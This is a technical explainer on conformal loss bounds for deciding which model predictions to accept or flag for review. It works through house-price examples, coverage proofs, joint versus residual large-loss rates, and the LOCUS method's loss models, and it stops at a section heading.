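# Flagging high-risk inputs with conformal loss bounds: how the tolerance and the threshold decide what is flagged and what slips through

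## What does it mean to flag an input by a bound on its loss?

Flagging by a loss bound is a way to decide, for each input, whether to act on a model's prediction or have it reviewed first. The model (the *predictor*) is fixed. It takes an input, such as the description of a house, and returns a prediction, such as a price. A second calculation takes the same input and returns an upper limit on how wrong that prediction is likely to be, in the units of the error, here dollars. If the limit is low enough, the user accepts the prediction. Otherwise, the user flags the input and hands it to a human expert or a slower, better procedure.

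Flagging is needed because an ordinary predictor gives an answer for every input. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that may decline to predict, gives two reasons why some of those answers are wrong. The first is that, for some inputs, the outcome may be too variable or the model may have the wrong form, and more data of the same kind fixes neither problem. The second is that a new input may be unlike anything in the training data. A price estimate looks the same whether or not it has these problems, and *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) warns that such failures are often silent.

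### The terms

A predictor g takes the input X of a new case and predicts its outcome Y. A loss function L, such as absolute error, squared error or a measure specific to the field, scores a prediction against the true outcome, with larger values for worse predictions. The *realized loss*, Z = L(g(X), Y), is the loss of the deployed prediction, and it can't be calculated until Y is known. The *tolerance*, τ, is the largest loss the user considers acceptable, and any loss above it is a *large loss*.

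In an example with house prices from King County in the United States, *Locus* (Barreto, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) takes the absolute error in price as the loss and sets the tolerance at 70,000 dollars. The predictor gave 208,040 dollars for one house, which sold for 219,950, a loss of about 11,910. It gave 1,648,520 dollars for another, which sold for 2,200,000, a loss of 551,480. Only the first loss is within the tolerance, so only the first prediction was fine to use, but this was not yet known on the day of the prediction because neither sale price was available.

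What is available on that day is the *loss bound*, U_α(x), a calibrated upper bound on the loss at input x. The *level*, α, is the fraction of all cases in which the bound may fail:

P(Z ≤ U_α(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

At α = 10%, the bounds for the two houses were 43,580 and 554,590 dollars. The rule accepts an input if U_α(x) ≤ λ, where λ is the *acceptance threshold*, and flags it otherwise. By default λ = τ, so the rule accepts the first house and sends the second to review.

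The threshold and the tolerance should have separate symbols even though they often take the same value. The tolerance defines a bad outcome, while the threshold λ sets how strict the screening is. A user who faces too many flags can raise λ to 90,000 dollars and leave the tolerance unchanged, so an error of 90,000 dollars still counts as unacceptable.

The bounds start from a *loss model*, which is fitted on labelled cases and describes how the realized loss is distributed for a given input. A correction is then applied using labelled cases held back for that purpose. The labelled cases used to build the bound are the *calibration sample*. A separate *validation sample* is used afterwards to tune a threshold. The *exceedance probability* p(x), which no one observes, is the true probability that the loss at input x exceeds the tolerance.

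### A thousand cases

Suppose we have applied such a rule to 1,000 cases and now know every true outcome. The loss was above the tolerance in 300 cases. The rule accepted 400 cases, including 20 of those 300. The other counts follow by subtraction.

| | Loss within the tolerance | Loss above the tolerance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Flagged | 320 | 280 | 600 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

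The *flagged fraction* is the share of all cases sent for review, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. The *residual large-loss rate* is the share of accepted cases whose loss exceeds the tolerance, here 20 of 400, or 5%. The *joint large-loss rate* is the share of all cases that are accepted and have a loss above the tolerance, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. It equals the acceptance rate times the residual large-loss rate, 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02.

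The screening was useful here, since accepting every prediction would have left a large-loss rate of 30%. But more than half of the flagged cases, 320 of 600, had predictions that the user could safely have used.

The 5% residual rate and the 2% joint rate count the same 20 mistakes, so they are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. If a stricter rule accepts only 100 cases and 20 of them are still bad, the joint rate stays at 2% while the residual rate rises to 20%. A rule that accepts only 20 cases and is wrong on all of them also has a joint rate of 2%. A low joint rate can therefore mean that the accepted predictions are good, or merely that there are few of them.

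*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) makes the same distinction for losses of any size. Its marginal deployment risk is the expected loss from accepted predictions, averaged over all cases, and its selective deployment risk is the average loss per accepted prediction. If each case is scored 1 for a large loss and 0 otherwise, these correspond to the joint rate and the residual rate. Bai and Jin recommend the first measure to a user with a fixed budget for total harm, and the second to a user who wants only low-risk cases to be accepted. A clinician about to rely on an accepted prediction is the second kind of user. The *target rate*, η, is the residual large-loss rate that such a user is willing to accept.

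### Where the 90% comes from

The claim that a bound fails in at most 10% of cases rests on a counting argument. Given 99 calibration cases with known losses and a new case whose loss is unknown, the argument assumes that all 100 are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable, but Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that the argument needs only exchangeability, not independence. House sales in a market where the errors grow every month are not exchangeable, because the newest loss is more likely than the others to be the largest.

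If the 99 calibration losses and the new loss are sorted from smallest to largest, with no ties, the new loss is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. It is in the first 90 exactly when at most 89 calibration losses are smaller than it, which means the 90th smallest is larger. The user therefore takes the 90th smallest calibration loss as the bound, and the new loss has a 10% chance of exceeding it.

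Statisticians call conformal prediction distribution-free because the ranks of exchangeable values are uniform whatever the distribution of the values, as *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

For n calibration values the rule is to take the k-th smallest, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This value is the *conformal quantile*. The "+ 1" stands for the new case, which occupies a place in the line too. With 100 calibration values, the 90th smallest would cover the new one with probability only 90/101, or 89.1%. The formula asks for the 91st, which gives 90.1%. With eight values it asks for the ninth smallest, and there isn't one. The proof in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) covers that situation by adding an infinite value to the list. In practice an infinite bound means that the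 user flags everything until more labelled cases arrive.

Rounding up makes the bound only slightly conservative. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows that, without ties, the probability that the bound holds lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The procedure is called *split conformal prediction* because it uses one part of the data to fit models and another for the ranking. The ranking needs separate data because a predictor usually does better on the cases it was trained on than on new ones. Losses on training cases would therefore be too small, and the new case would no longer be exchangeable with them.

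The 90% is also an average over the random draws of both the calibration sample and the new case. For a particular calibration sample of 99 independent cases, the bound's true success rate will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%.

### From one number for everybody to a number for each input

Applying the counting argument directly to the losses gives every house the same bound, so the rule flags either every house or none. Suppose 30% of losses exceed the tolerance. At α = 10%, the bound is roughly the 90th percentile of the losses, which is above the tolerance, so the rule flags every house. At α = 40%, the bound drops to roughly the 60th percentile, which is below the tolerance, and the rule accepts every house. LOCUS, the method of Barreto and colleagues, gets a different bound for each input by ranking the losses according to where each fell within the distribution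 that the loss model predicted for it.

Average accuracy has the same defect as the constant bound. Suppose two predictors of house prices both have a mean absolute error of 30,000 dollars. The first is wrong by 30,000 on every house, while the second is exactly right on nine houses in ten and wrong by 300,000 on the tenth. If the tolerance is 70,000, the first predictor's loss never exceeds it, but the second's does on 10% of houses.

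Reporting the share of large losses fixes that confusion, but it still doesn't tell the user whether to use a particular prediction. That depends on p(x) at that input, while the share gives only the average of p(x) over all inputs, which is 30% in the thousand-case example. If p(x) is 30% for every input, no screening rule can do better than picking cases at random. The average is also 30% if the predictor is sure to fail on 300 inputs and safe on the other 700, but then a perfect rule would flag exactly those 300. Barreto and colleagues argue that measures such as accuracy or root mean squared error are global by construction and so can't tell the user whether to use a particular prediction.

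A loss bound comes closer to answering that question but doesn't fully answer it, because its level is also an average. Suppose the bounds fail for 4% of 900 ordinary cases and 64% of 100 unusual ones. That is 36 + 64 = 100 failures in 1,000 cases, exactly the 10% allowed. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that an overall limit on the error rate among accepted cases can likewise hold while a minority group exceeds it, and that nothing in the procedure detects this. How well the bound tracks the risk of an individual input depends on the loss model. Angelopoulos and Bates say much the same of conformal methods in general, since the guarantee holds even when a useless score makes the results useless.

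### From the reject option to loss bounds

The idea of letting a predictor decline is much older than the conformal machinery. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best possible rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system, given the costs of errors and rejections, and a general relation between how often such a system errs and how often it rejects. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, follows the line from an earlier paper of Chow's, in 1957, to the work of El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010, under the name *selective prediction*. Its two standard measures are coverage, the share of cases accepted, and selective risk, the average loss among them:

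selective risk = E[loss × accepted] / E[accepted],

where "accepted" is 1 or 0. In the table above coverage is 40%, and with large losses scored as 1 the selective risk is the residual rate of 5%. (Writers on conformal prediction use "coverage" for something else, the probability that a bound or a set holds.) Most of this work concerned classification, where any wrong label counts as an error. For numerical predictions, as Hendrickx and colleagues observe, one needs a tolerance above zero so that small errors can pass.

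Conformal prediction began separately, with Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the late 1990s. It attaches to each prediction a set of plausible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Bates and colleagues extended the guarantee in 2021 from missing the true outcome to any loss that shrinks as the set grows. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, then bounded the expected loss on the next case. Their rule picks the smallest setting of the set's size at which

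(sum of the n calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest loss possible. The conformal quantile is a special case. Let the loss be 1 when a calibration value lies above the cut-off and 0 otherwise, so that B = 1. With 99 values and α = 10%, the number of values above the cut-off plus one may be at most ten. So at most nine values may lie above it, and the cut-off is again the 90th smallest.

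Conformal risk control bounds the average loss over all cases, accepted or not. Limiting the average loss among accepted cases is harder, as *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out, because that average is divided by the number of accepted cases, which is random. Several recent methods combine selection with conformal calibration. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) first selects cases by a confidence cut-off, then runs conformal risk control on those cases. In March 2026 Bai and Jin published a procedure that outputs the decision to trust or abstain. LOCUS, from the same month, outputs the bound itself in the units of the loss, such as dollars, so a user can rank cases by it before choosing a threshold.

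## How is the loss bound for one input computed?

To compute a loss bound with LOCUS, the user splits the calibration sample in two, fits a loss model on one half, measures that model's error on the other half, and uses the corrected model to get the bound for a new input. In the house-price data of Barreto and colleagues, 40% of 21,613 sales trained the predictor and another 40% formed the calibration sample, which was split randomly into halves of about 4,320 sales each.

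### The four steps

The user runs the predictor on every case in the two halves, D₁ and D₂, and computes the realized loss Z for each. The remaining steps use only the pair (X, Z) for each house, where X is the house's description and Z is the dollar error of its predicted price.

On D₁ the user fits the loss model F(z | x), an estimate of the probability that the loss at input x is at most z. Any method that outputs a full distribution will do. Laplante (2026), in *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores*, points out that this can be much easier than modelling the outcome, because the loss is a single number even where the outcome has many parts. A simple loss model is the exponential one,

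F(z | x) = 1 − exp(−z / s(x)),

where the scale s(x) is the average loss at x under the model. Laplante gives a case in which losses really have this form. If the outcome scatters around the prediction with Laplace noise, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak, then the absolute error is exponential, and its scale can vary with the input.

For each case in D₂, the user computes W = F(Z | X), the share of the modelled loss distribution at or below the realized loss. A loss of 30,000 dollars on a house with s = 40,000 gives W = 0.53, which is ordinary for such a house. A loss of only 15,000 dollars on a house with s = 10,000 gives W = 0.78, which is on the high side.

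If the loss model were correct, the W values would spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 90% of them would lie below 0.90. If the model underestimates losses, the W values cluster near 1. To measure this shift, the user takes the conformal quantile t of the W values. With n cases in D₂, t is the k-th smallest W, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as before, and t = 1 if k = n + 1.

The bound at a new input is the loss at which the modelled distribution reaches t:

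U_α(x) = F⁻¹(t | x).

A user who wants a different level needs only a new t, since neither the loss model nor the W values depend on α.

### An exponential example

For the exponential model, F⁻¹(t | x) = −s(x) ln(1 − t). If α = 10% and the conformal quantile of the W values is 0.93, the bound is −ln(0.07) s(x) = 2.66 s(x). Without the conformal correction, it would be 2.30 s(x). At a tolerance of $70,000, the rule treats three houses as follows.

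| Scale s(x) | Bound with 0.90 | Bound with t = 0.93 | Modelled chance of a loss above 70,000 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 46,100 | 53,200 | 3.0% | accept |
| 28,000 | 64,500 | 74,500 | 8.2% | flag |
| 40,000 | 92,100 | 106,400 | 17.4% | flag |

The correction changes the decision for the house with s = 28,000. Because U_α(x) ≤ τ exactly when F(τ | x) ≥ t, the rule accepts a house when the modelled chance of a loss above τ is at most 1 − t, here 7%. The limit is 7% rather than 10% because this loss model understates losses.

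The quantile would be 0.93 if, for instance, the true average loss were 1.155 s(x) at every house. The uncorrected bound would then fail in 13.6% of cases, and the corrected bound would fail in 10% of cases at every house. A single number can correct the bound at every house here because the model is wrong by the same factor everywhere.

Calibration can't correct errors in s(x) that differ between houses. Suppose the true average loss is s(x) for half the houses and 1.5 s(x) for the other half. Then t is about 0.945 and the bound is 2.90 s(x). The loss exceeds the bound for 5.5% of the first half and 14.5% of the second, which still averages 10%.

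### Why the bound holds

The theorem of Barreto and colleagues has two parts. If the cases are independent draws from one population, then

P(Z ≤ U_α(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

If, in addition, no two W values are equal, then

P(Z ≤ U_α(X)) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

To prove it, hold D₁ fixed, so that F is one fixed function. Neither the n cases in D₂ nor the new case had any influence on that function. Applying it to n + 1 independent cases therefore gives n + 1 exchangeable values, W₁ to Wₙ and the new case's W. The counting argument for raw losses now works for these values. The new W is at most the k-th smallest of the others with probability at least k/(n + 1), and k is at least (1 − α)(n + 1), so

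P(W ≤ t) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The last step is to convert W back to dollars. Because F(z | x) rises with z, F(Z | X) ≤ t exactly when Z ≤ F⁻¹(t | X), where F⁻¹(t | X) is the loss bound. The two events therefore have the same probability for every possible D₁, and so also on average over D₁.

Without ties, the bound holds with probability exactly k/(n + 1). Rounding up adds less than one, so k < (1 − α)(n + 1) + 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives the upper limit on the probability, 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 4,322 house sales in D₂, k is 3,891 and the probability is 90.01%. With 206 cases, as in the smallest data set that Barreto and colleagues used, k is 187 and the probability is 90.3%.

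Converting back to dollars assumes that F is continuous and strictly increasing in z. Many programs instead represent F by a finite number of simulated losses, which makes it a step function. With 500 simulated losses, W can only be a multiple of 1/500, so ties are unavoidable in a large D₂ and the upper limit no longer applies. Laplante breaks ties by adding a small amount of continuous random noise to the scores.

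The proof doesn't depend on F being accurate, so the theorem would hold even for a loss model that assigned scales to houses at random.

As with raw losses, the probability is an average over calibration samples. The bound's true success rate varies from sample to sample and follows a beta distribution when there are no ties, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives its variance as about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). At α = 10%, the success rate typically deviates from its mean by half a percentage point with 4,322 calibration cases and by two points with 206. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration cases enough for most purposes. In LOCUS, those 1,000 have to be in D₂, because the cases in D₁ do not reduce the variation in t.

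Barreto and colleagues checked the 90% bound on 13 regression data sets, with 30 runs on each. Without their adjustment for sparse data, the bounds held for between 88.7% and 91.1% of test cases. Several data sets came in just under 90%, although the paper describes the results as consistently at least 90%. The shortfalls are small enough to be chance, and the lowest figure comes from a data set with only about 150 test cases.

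### Without a useful loss model, every input gets the same bound

Suppose the loss model ignores the input, so that F(z | x) = F₀(z) for every x. Since F₀ rises with z, the W values are in the same order as the raw losses. The k-th smallest W therefore belongs to the k-th smallest loss, Z₍ₖ₎, and t = F₀(Z₍ₖ₎). Applying the inverse gives

U_α(x) = F₀⁻¹(F₀(Z₍ₖ₎)) = Z₍ₖ₎.

This bound is the conformal quantile of the raw losses and does not depend on F₀. Because it is constant, the rule again either accepts every input or flags every input. In LOCUS all inputs share the same t, so any difference between their bounds must come from the loss model.

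*Distributional conformal prediction* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2019) solves the same problem for prediction intervals by calibrating ranks like W. In the paper's example, the predictor is perfect on average, but its errors grow in proportion to an input x that lies between 0 and 1. A constant 90% bound on the absolute error is about 0.97, and it fails 33% of the time at x = 1 and 5% of the time at x = 0.5. The bound from ranks is 1.64x, and it fails 10% of the time at every x. Chernozhukov and colleagues also found that, on daily US stock returns from 1926 to 2021, 90% intervals of constant width could cover as few as about 50% of returns when recent volatility was high.

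*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) adapts to uneven noise differently, by estimating quantiles for each input and then shifting them all by one constant. For losses, this would add the same number of dollars to every bound, whereas LOCUS with the exponential model multiplies every bound by the same factor. In the example above, the LOCUS correction adds 7,100 dollars at s = 20,000 and 14,300 at s = 40,000. Scaling seems more sensible if a model that understates losses does so roughly in proportion to their size.

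### The two loss models

The exponential model makes the arithmetic easy but is probably too simple for real losses. It makes the 90% bound the same multiple of the 50% bound at every input, whereas the multiple ranges from 2.5 to 4.9 across six King County houses that Barreto and colleagues list. For two of those houses, the order of the bounds also reverses. The bounds are 17,940 and 24,870 dollars at α = 50%, but 67,930 and 67,210 dollars at α = 10%, because the house with the lower typical error has a slightly heavier tail. A loss model therefore has to capture the shape of the loss distribution as well as its size.

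Barreto and colleagues tried two models that can vary the distribution in this way to different degrees. Both produce many plausible versions of the loss distribution at x, and F is the average of these versions:

F(z | x) ≈ (1/S) × [F(z | x, θ₁) + … + F(z | x, θ_S)],

where each θ is one set of model parameters.

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) model a function as the sum of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts inputs into groups with a few yes-or-no questions and assigns a number to each group. Barreto and colleagues used 100 trees for the mean of the loss and another 100 for the logarithm of its spread, and assumed that the loss is normally distributed with that mean and spread. The fitting algorithm draws thousands of sets of trees, favouring those that fit D₁ well, and each draw gives one version of the loss distribution.

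The other model is a mixture density network, a neural network that takes x and outputs the weights, means and spreads of several normal distributions. Their weighted sum can be skewed or heavy-tailed. Barreto and colleagues used one hidden layer of 64 units and five normal distributions. They also used dropout, which switches off each hidden unit at random, with a probability of 40%. Dropout is usually on only during training, but they kept it on during prediction too, so repeated passes gave different answers, and they averaged over 500 passes.

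In *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025) had already developed this construction for any conformal score, and LOCUS applies it with the realized loss as the score. If the loss is the absolute error, U_α(x) is half the width of the prediction interval their method would give. They compared methods on 13 data sets, using a measure that penalizes both wide intervals and missed outcomes. For intervals built from absolute errors, the network was among the best methods on 12 data sets and BART on eight. This is some reason to prefer the network, but good interval widths do not guarantee good flagging decisions.

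The normal distribution in the BART model is an odd choice for absolute errors, which are never negative. With a mean and spread of 20,000 dollars each, it puts 16% of the probability below zero. This may do less harm than it seems, because the shape of the loss model can be wrong as long as it is wrong in the same way at every input. Suppose the true losses are exponential and the loss model is normal, with mean and spread both equal to the correct s(x). The model is then wrong at every house, but W depends only on the ratio Z/s(x), whose distribution is the same at every house. The conformal quantile is 0.904, and the bound is s(x) + 1.30 s(x) = 2.30 s(x), which is exactly right. Laplante proves that, for independent cases, a conformal bound has the same success rate at every input, for all levels and sample sizes, if and only if the distribution of the score (here W) doesn't depend on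 the input.

### Raising the bound where data are sparse

A loss model has little evidence about an input unlike anything in D₁. Cabezas and colleagues illustrate the danger with a data set that has a gap, where ordinary conformal intervals stay narrow. Averaging over versions of the model helps somewhat, because the versions tend to disagree where there are few cases, and an average of different distributions is wider than a typical one. But the effect can be small. Suppose the versions give exponential loss distributions for a remote house, with scales spread evenly between 10,000 and 30,000 dollars. At t = 0.93, their average gives a bound of about 55,000 dollars, barely more than the 53,200 from a single version with scale 20,000.

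Barreto and colleagues therefore offer a more cautious way to combine the versions. For each z, they take a low quantile of the S values of F(z | x, θ) instead of their average. A lower F means more probability on large losses, which raises the bound. The quantile level γ(x) depends on how isolated the input is.

The user first measures r(x), the distance from x to its 50th nearest neighbour in D₁, after putting all features on a common scale. (For images or text, distances between the predictor's internal representations can take the place of distances between features.) The user then compares r(x) with the median distance r₅₀ and the 90th-percentile distance r₉₀ among the cases in D₁:

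c(x) = (r(x) − r₅₀) / (r₉₀ − r₅₀),

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The quantile level is

γ(x) = 0.9 − 0.75 / (1 + exp(−c(x))).

An input at the median distance has γ = 0.525, one at the 90th percentile has γ = 0.35, and γ falls towards 0.15 as the distance grows.

For exponential versions, a larger scale gives a lower F, so the 15% quantile of F corresponds to the 85th percentile of the scales, which is 27,000 dollars at the remote house. With t still at 0.93, the bound becomes 71,800 dollars, which exceeds the tolerance of 70,000, so the rule flags the house. With the same spread of scales, an input with γ = 0.525 would have a scale of 19,500 and a bound of 51,900, so the rule would accept it.

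In practice t wouldn't stay at 0.93, because the user also computes the W values with the adjusted F. The cases in D₂ and the new case then go through the same function, so the coverage theorem still applies. Raising the bounds at isolated inputs lowers the W values there, which tends to lower t and therefore the bounds at all inputs. In the densest regions γ is above one half, so the adjusted model uses a scale below the median of its versions. The adjustment therefore mostly lowers the bounds at familiar inputs and raises them at isolated ones, and it adds little to the bounds overall.

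On a wave-energy data set with 54,000 cases, the adjusted network's bounds held 92.3% of the time, above the theorem's maximum of 90.01% without ties. Barreto and colleagues don't explain the excess. It could come from ties, or from numerical error in the software, which finds the inverse of the adjusted F by repeated bisection. Either way, the bounds err on the safe side and are somewhat higher than they need to be.

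### When the bound is right at each input

No method can guarantee, for every possible population, that the bound holds with probability 1 − α at each input. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite proofs that any method with this guarantee would have to return infinitely large prediction sets with non-negligible probability. LOCUS achieves this probability at each input only in the limit of large samples, and only if the loss model is good enough.

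Barreto and colleagues prove that, as both halves of the calibration sample grow, U_α(x) converges to the true 1 − α quantile of the loss at x, and the probability that the bound holds at x converges to 1 − α. They make three assumptions:

1. At a randomly drawn input, the largest difference between F and the true loss distribution, over all values of z, shrinks to zero in probability.
2. The same is true at the particular input x.
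3. The true loss distribution is continuous at almost every input and at x, and at x its 1 − α quantile is unique.

The proof follows the steps of the algorithm. If F is nearly right for most inputs, the W values are nearly uniform, so t approaches 1 − α. If F is also nearly right at x, the inverse of F at t approaches the true quantile at x.

The convergence theorem depends mostly on its assumptions about F, and neither of the two loss models is sure to satisfy them. BART with a normal distribution can't converge to the true distribution of an absolute error, because a normal distribution always puts some probability below zero. The network is more flexible, but with dropout fixed at 40% its passes may keep giving different results however much data it is trained on. The theorem therefore doesn't cover these models' bounds, though the bounds can still be good, as the example with normal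 and exponential distributions showed.

For finite samples, Laplante has a more useful result. Assume independent cases and a continuous F. Then the success rate at x differs from the average success rate by no more than

(error of F at x) + (average error of F over all inputs),

where "error" means the largest difference between F and the true loss distribution over all z. Take again the houses of which half have a true average loss of 1.5 s(x). The error is 14.8 percentage points for those houses and zero for the rest, so the average error is 7.4 points. For the well-modelled half the limit is 7.4 points, and with a large D₂ the actual gap comes this close at a level of about 37%. At the 10% level it is 4.5 points. Even a house whose losses the model describes perfectly can have a bound with the wrong success rate, because t also reflects the model's mistakes elsewhere.

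A user normally doesn't know F's error. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) derives limits that don't require it. Since the average failure rate is at most α, the share of inputs with a failure rate above α/δ is at most δ, for any δ between 0 and 1. At α = 10% and δ = 20%, the bound fails at most half the time for at least 80% of inputs, which is a weak assurance for anyone deciding about a single house.

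The limit is tighter if success rates vary little between inputs. If their variance is 0.01, the bound fails at most 30% of the time for at least 80% of inputs. Colombo used nearest neighbours to estimate this variance for several conformal methods on four data sets, at a level of 5%, and found values between 0.007 and 0.015.

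## What is guaranteed when inputs with bounds within the tolerance are accepted?

If the rule accepts an input exactly when its loss bound is at most the tolerance, the joint large-loss rate is at most α:

P(Z > τ and U_α(X) ≤ τ) ≤ α.

At α = 10%, on average at most 100 in every 1,000 cases will be both accepted and bad. The residual large-loss rate has no such limit, and every accepted prediction could be bad.

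### Why the joint rate is at most α

Barreto and colleagues prove the guarantee in one step. Suppose the tolerance is 70,000 dollars and the rule accepts a house with a bound of 60,000, but the loss turns out to be 80,000. An accepted house's bound is never higher than the tolerance, so a loss above the tolerance is also above the bound. Losses exceed their bounds in at most a fraction α of all cases, so at most a fraction α of all houses are accepted and then have a loss above the tolerance.

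The same step works for any threshold λ below τ, but not for one above it. With λ = 90,000, the rule accepts a house with a bound of 85,000. If the loss on that house is 80,000, it is large even though the bound held.

The joint rate is usually well below α, because many failures of the bound don't lead to accepting a house with a large loss. Some occur at houses that are flagged. In others, the loss exceeds its bound but is still within the tolerance, such as a loss of 65,000 with a bound of 60,000. In one experiment on the house-price data, Barreto and colleagues set the tolerance so that about 30% of losses exceeded it. With BART as the loss model and α = 10%, the rule accepted 15.8% of houses, and 5.0% of those had large losses. The joint rate was therefore about 0.8%, less than a tenth of the theorem's 10% limit.

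### The tolerance can wait, but the level can't

Nothing in the proof depends on the value of τ. A tolerance at which a given house would be both accepted and bad exists only if its loss exceeds its bound, so

P(U_α(X) ≤ τ < Z for some τ) ≤ α.

The user can therefore choose the tolerance after looking at the data, or use a different one for each house. For example, the tolerance could be 10% of the predicted price, which is about $20,800 for the house predicted at $208,040 and about $164,900 for the one at $1,648,520. Their bounds were $43,580 and $554,590, so the rule would now flag both, and the joint rate would still be at most 10%.

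The level α has to stay fixed because, according to *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023), the coverage guarantee no longer holds if α depends on the data. Suppose a user starts with α = 10% and tries 20% whenever a house fails to pass. Bounds fall as α rises, so any house that passes at 10% also passes at 20%. The user is therefore applying the 20% rule and can claim only a joint rate of 20%, even if most of the accepted houses passed at 10%. The paper's remedy is a confidence band for the whole distribution of the calibration scores, which covers all levels at once.

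### How much the joint guarantee is worth

If 30% of all losses exceed the tolerance and at most 10% of cases are both accepted and bad, the rule must flag at least two thirds of the large losses. In general it flags at least a share

1 − α / P(Z > τ)

of them. This sounds better than it is, because flagging two thirds of all houses by lot would achieve the same.

The guarantee is useful only if the user sets α below the overall rate of large losses. If α is 10% and only 4% of losses exceed the tolerance, a user could accept every prediction and still meet the guarantee, with a joint rate of 4%.

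The joint rate, like the coverage probability it comes from, is an average over calibration samples, but a user has only one sample. According to Colombo, if the cases are independent, the bound's failure rate exceeds α + γ for at most a fraction exp(−2nγ²) of calibration samples. The joint rate can't exceed the failure rate, so the same limit applies to it. With n = 4,322 and α = 10%, the joint rate is at most 12% for about 97% of samples. With n = 206, the formula gives a limit of 19% at the same confidence. The formula is cautious, and the limits calculated from the beta distribution of the success rate are lower, at about 11% and 14%.

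### The accepted cases can be much worse than α

The residual rate is the joint rate divided by the acceptance rate, so

residual large-loss rate ≤ α / acceptance rate.

With α = 10% and 15.8% of houses accepted, this ceiling is 63%. If the rule accepts 10% of the inputs or fewer, the ceiling is 100% or more, so it excludes nothing. The table compares the ceiling with the medians that Barreto and colleagues report over 30 runs.

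| Data set and loss model | Accepted | Ceiling | Observed residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave energy, network | 52.9% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Medical spending, network | 33.1% | 30% | 5.3% |
| House prices, BART | 15.8% | 63% | 5.0% |
| Wave energy, BART | 5.3% | none | 4.3% |

The observed rates are far below the ceilings and also below α. Barreto and colleagues describe the residual rates as close to the target on nearly all data sets, but such rates are stable only on data sets where the rule accepted a fair number of cases.

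On five of the 13, the median accepted share was 0.5% or less with either model, and the residual rates there are mostly noise. On one of these, cycle, BART accepted no more than about five of roughly 960 test cases in nearly every run. Its residual rate had a median of 33% and ranged from 2.5% to 87% across runs.

A low residual rate therefore depends on the loss model, and a bad enough model can push the rate to 100%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 houses always have large losses. If the bounds are tiny for those 100 and huge for the other 900, the bounds hold for 90% of houses, but the rule accepts only the 100 with large losses.

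The calibration step in LOCUS doesn't prevent this. Suppose the predictor is wrong by 200,000 dollars on 8% of houses, and its losses on the other 92% are exponentially distributed with a mean of 25,000 dollars. Suppose also that the exponential loss model ranks the two groups in the wrong order, with s = 1,000 for the bad houses and s = 1,000,000 for the rest. The W values are then almost 1 at the bad houses and close to 0 elsewhere. With a large D₂, the conformal quantile is t = 0.0913 and the bound is 0.0957 s(x), which is 96 dollars at the bad houses and 95,700 dollars at the others.

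These bounds hold for 97.8% of the other houses, which is 90% of all houses, as guaranteed. At a tolerance of 70,000, the rule accepts the bad houses and flags the rest. The joint rate is 8%, which is within the guarantee, but the residual rate is 100% because every accepted house has a loss above the tolerance. Accepting every house would have given a large-loss rate of 13.6%.

No sensible loss model would fail this badly, but milder versions are plausible. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor whose predicted ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. If those young patients also had the narrowest ranges, a rule that accepted narrow ranges would be more likely to accept theirs. Accepting inputs with low bounds generally has this tendency, because a bound that is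 too low is more likely to fall within the tolerance.

### When the residual rate does stay below α

Barreto and colleagues prove that the residual rate is at most α if the bound is valid at every input, meaning that

P(Z > U_α(x) | X = x) ≤ α for almost every x.

At an accepted input, the bound is no higher than the tolerance, so the loss exceeds the tolerance no more often than it exceeds the bound. The probability p(x) that the loss exceeds the tolerance is therefore at most α at each accepted input, and so is the residual rate, which is the average of p(x) over accepted inputs. The bounds need to be valid only at accepted inputs, so bounds that are too low at flagged inputs do not affect this guarantee.

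Their other result builds on the convergence of U_α(x) to the true 1 − α quantile when the loss model is consistent. That quantile is at most τ exactly when p(x) ≤ α, so the rule approaches

accept x if p(x) ≤ α.

The theorem does not cover the case where p(x) equals α exactly. The true quantile then equals τ, and the estimated bound can fall on either side of τ however large the sample is.

Under the limit rule, the residual rate is the average of p(x) over inputs where p(x) is at most α, so it is normally well below α. If p(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 60%, for example, the overall large-loss rate is 30%. At α = 10%, the rule accepts the one-sixth of inputs with p(x) below 10%, and the residual rate is 5%. The house-price results are close to this, with 15.8% of inputs accepted and a residual rate of 5.0%. A good loss model could produce these results, but they don't prove that the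 model used was right.

### Why no method can promise validity at every input

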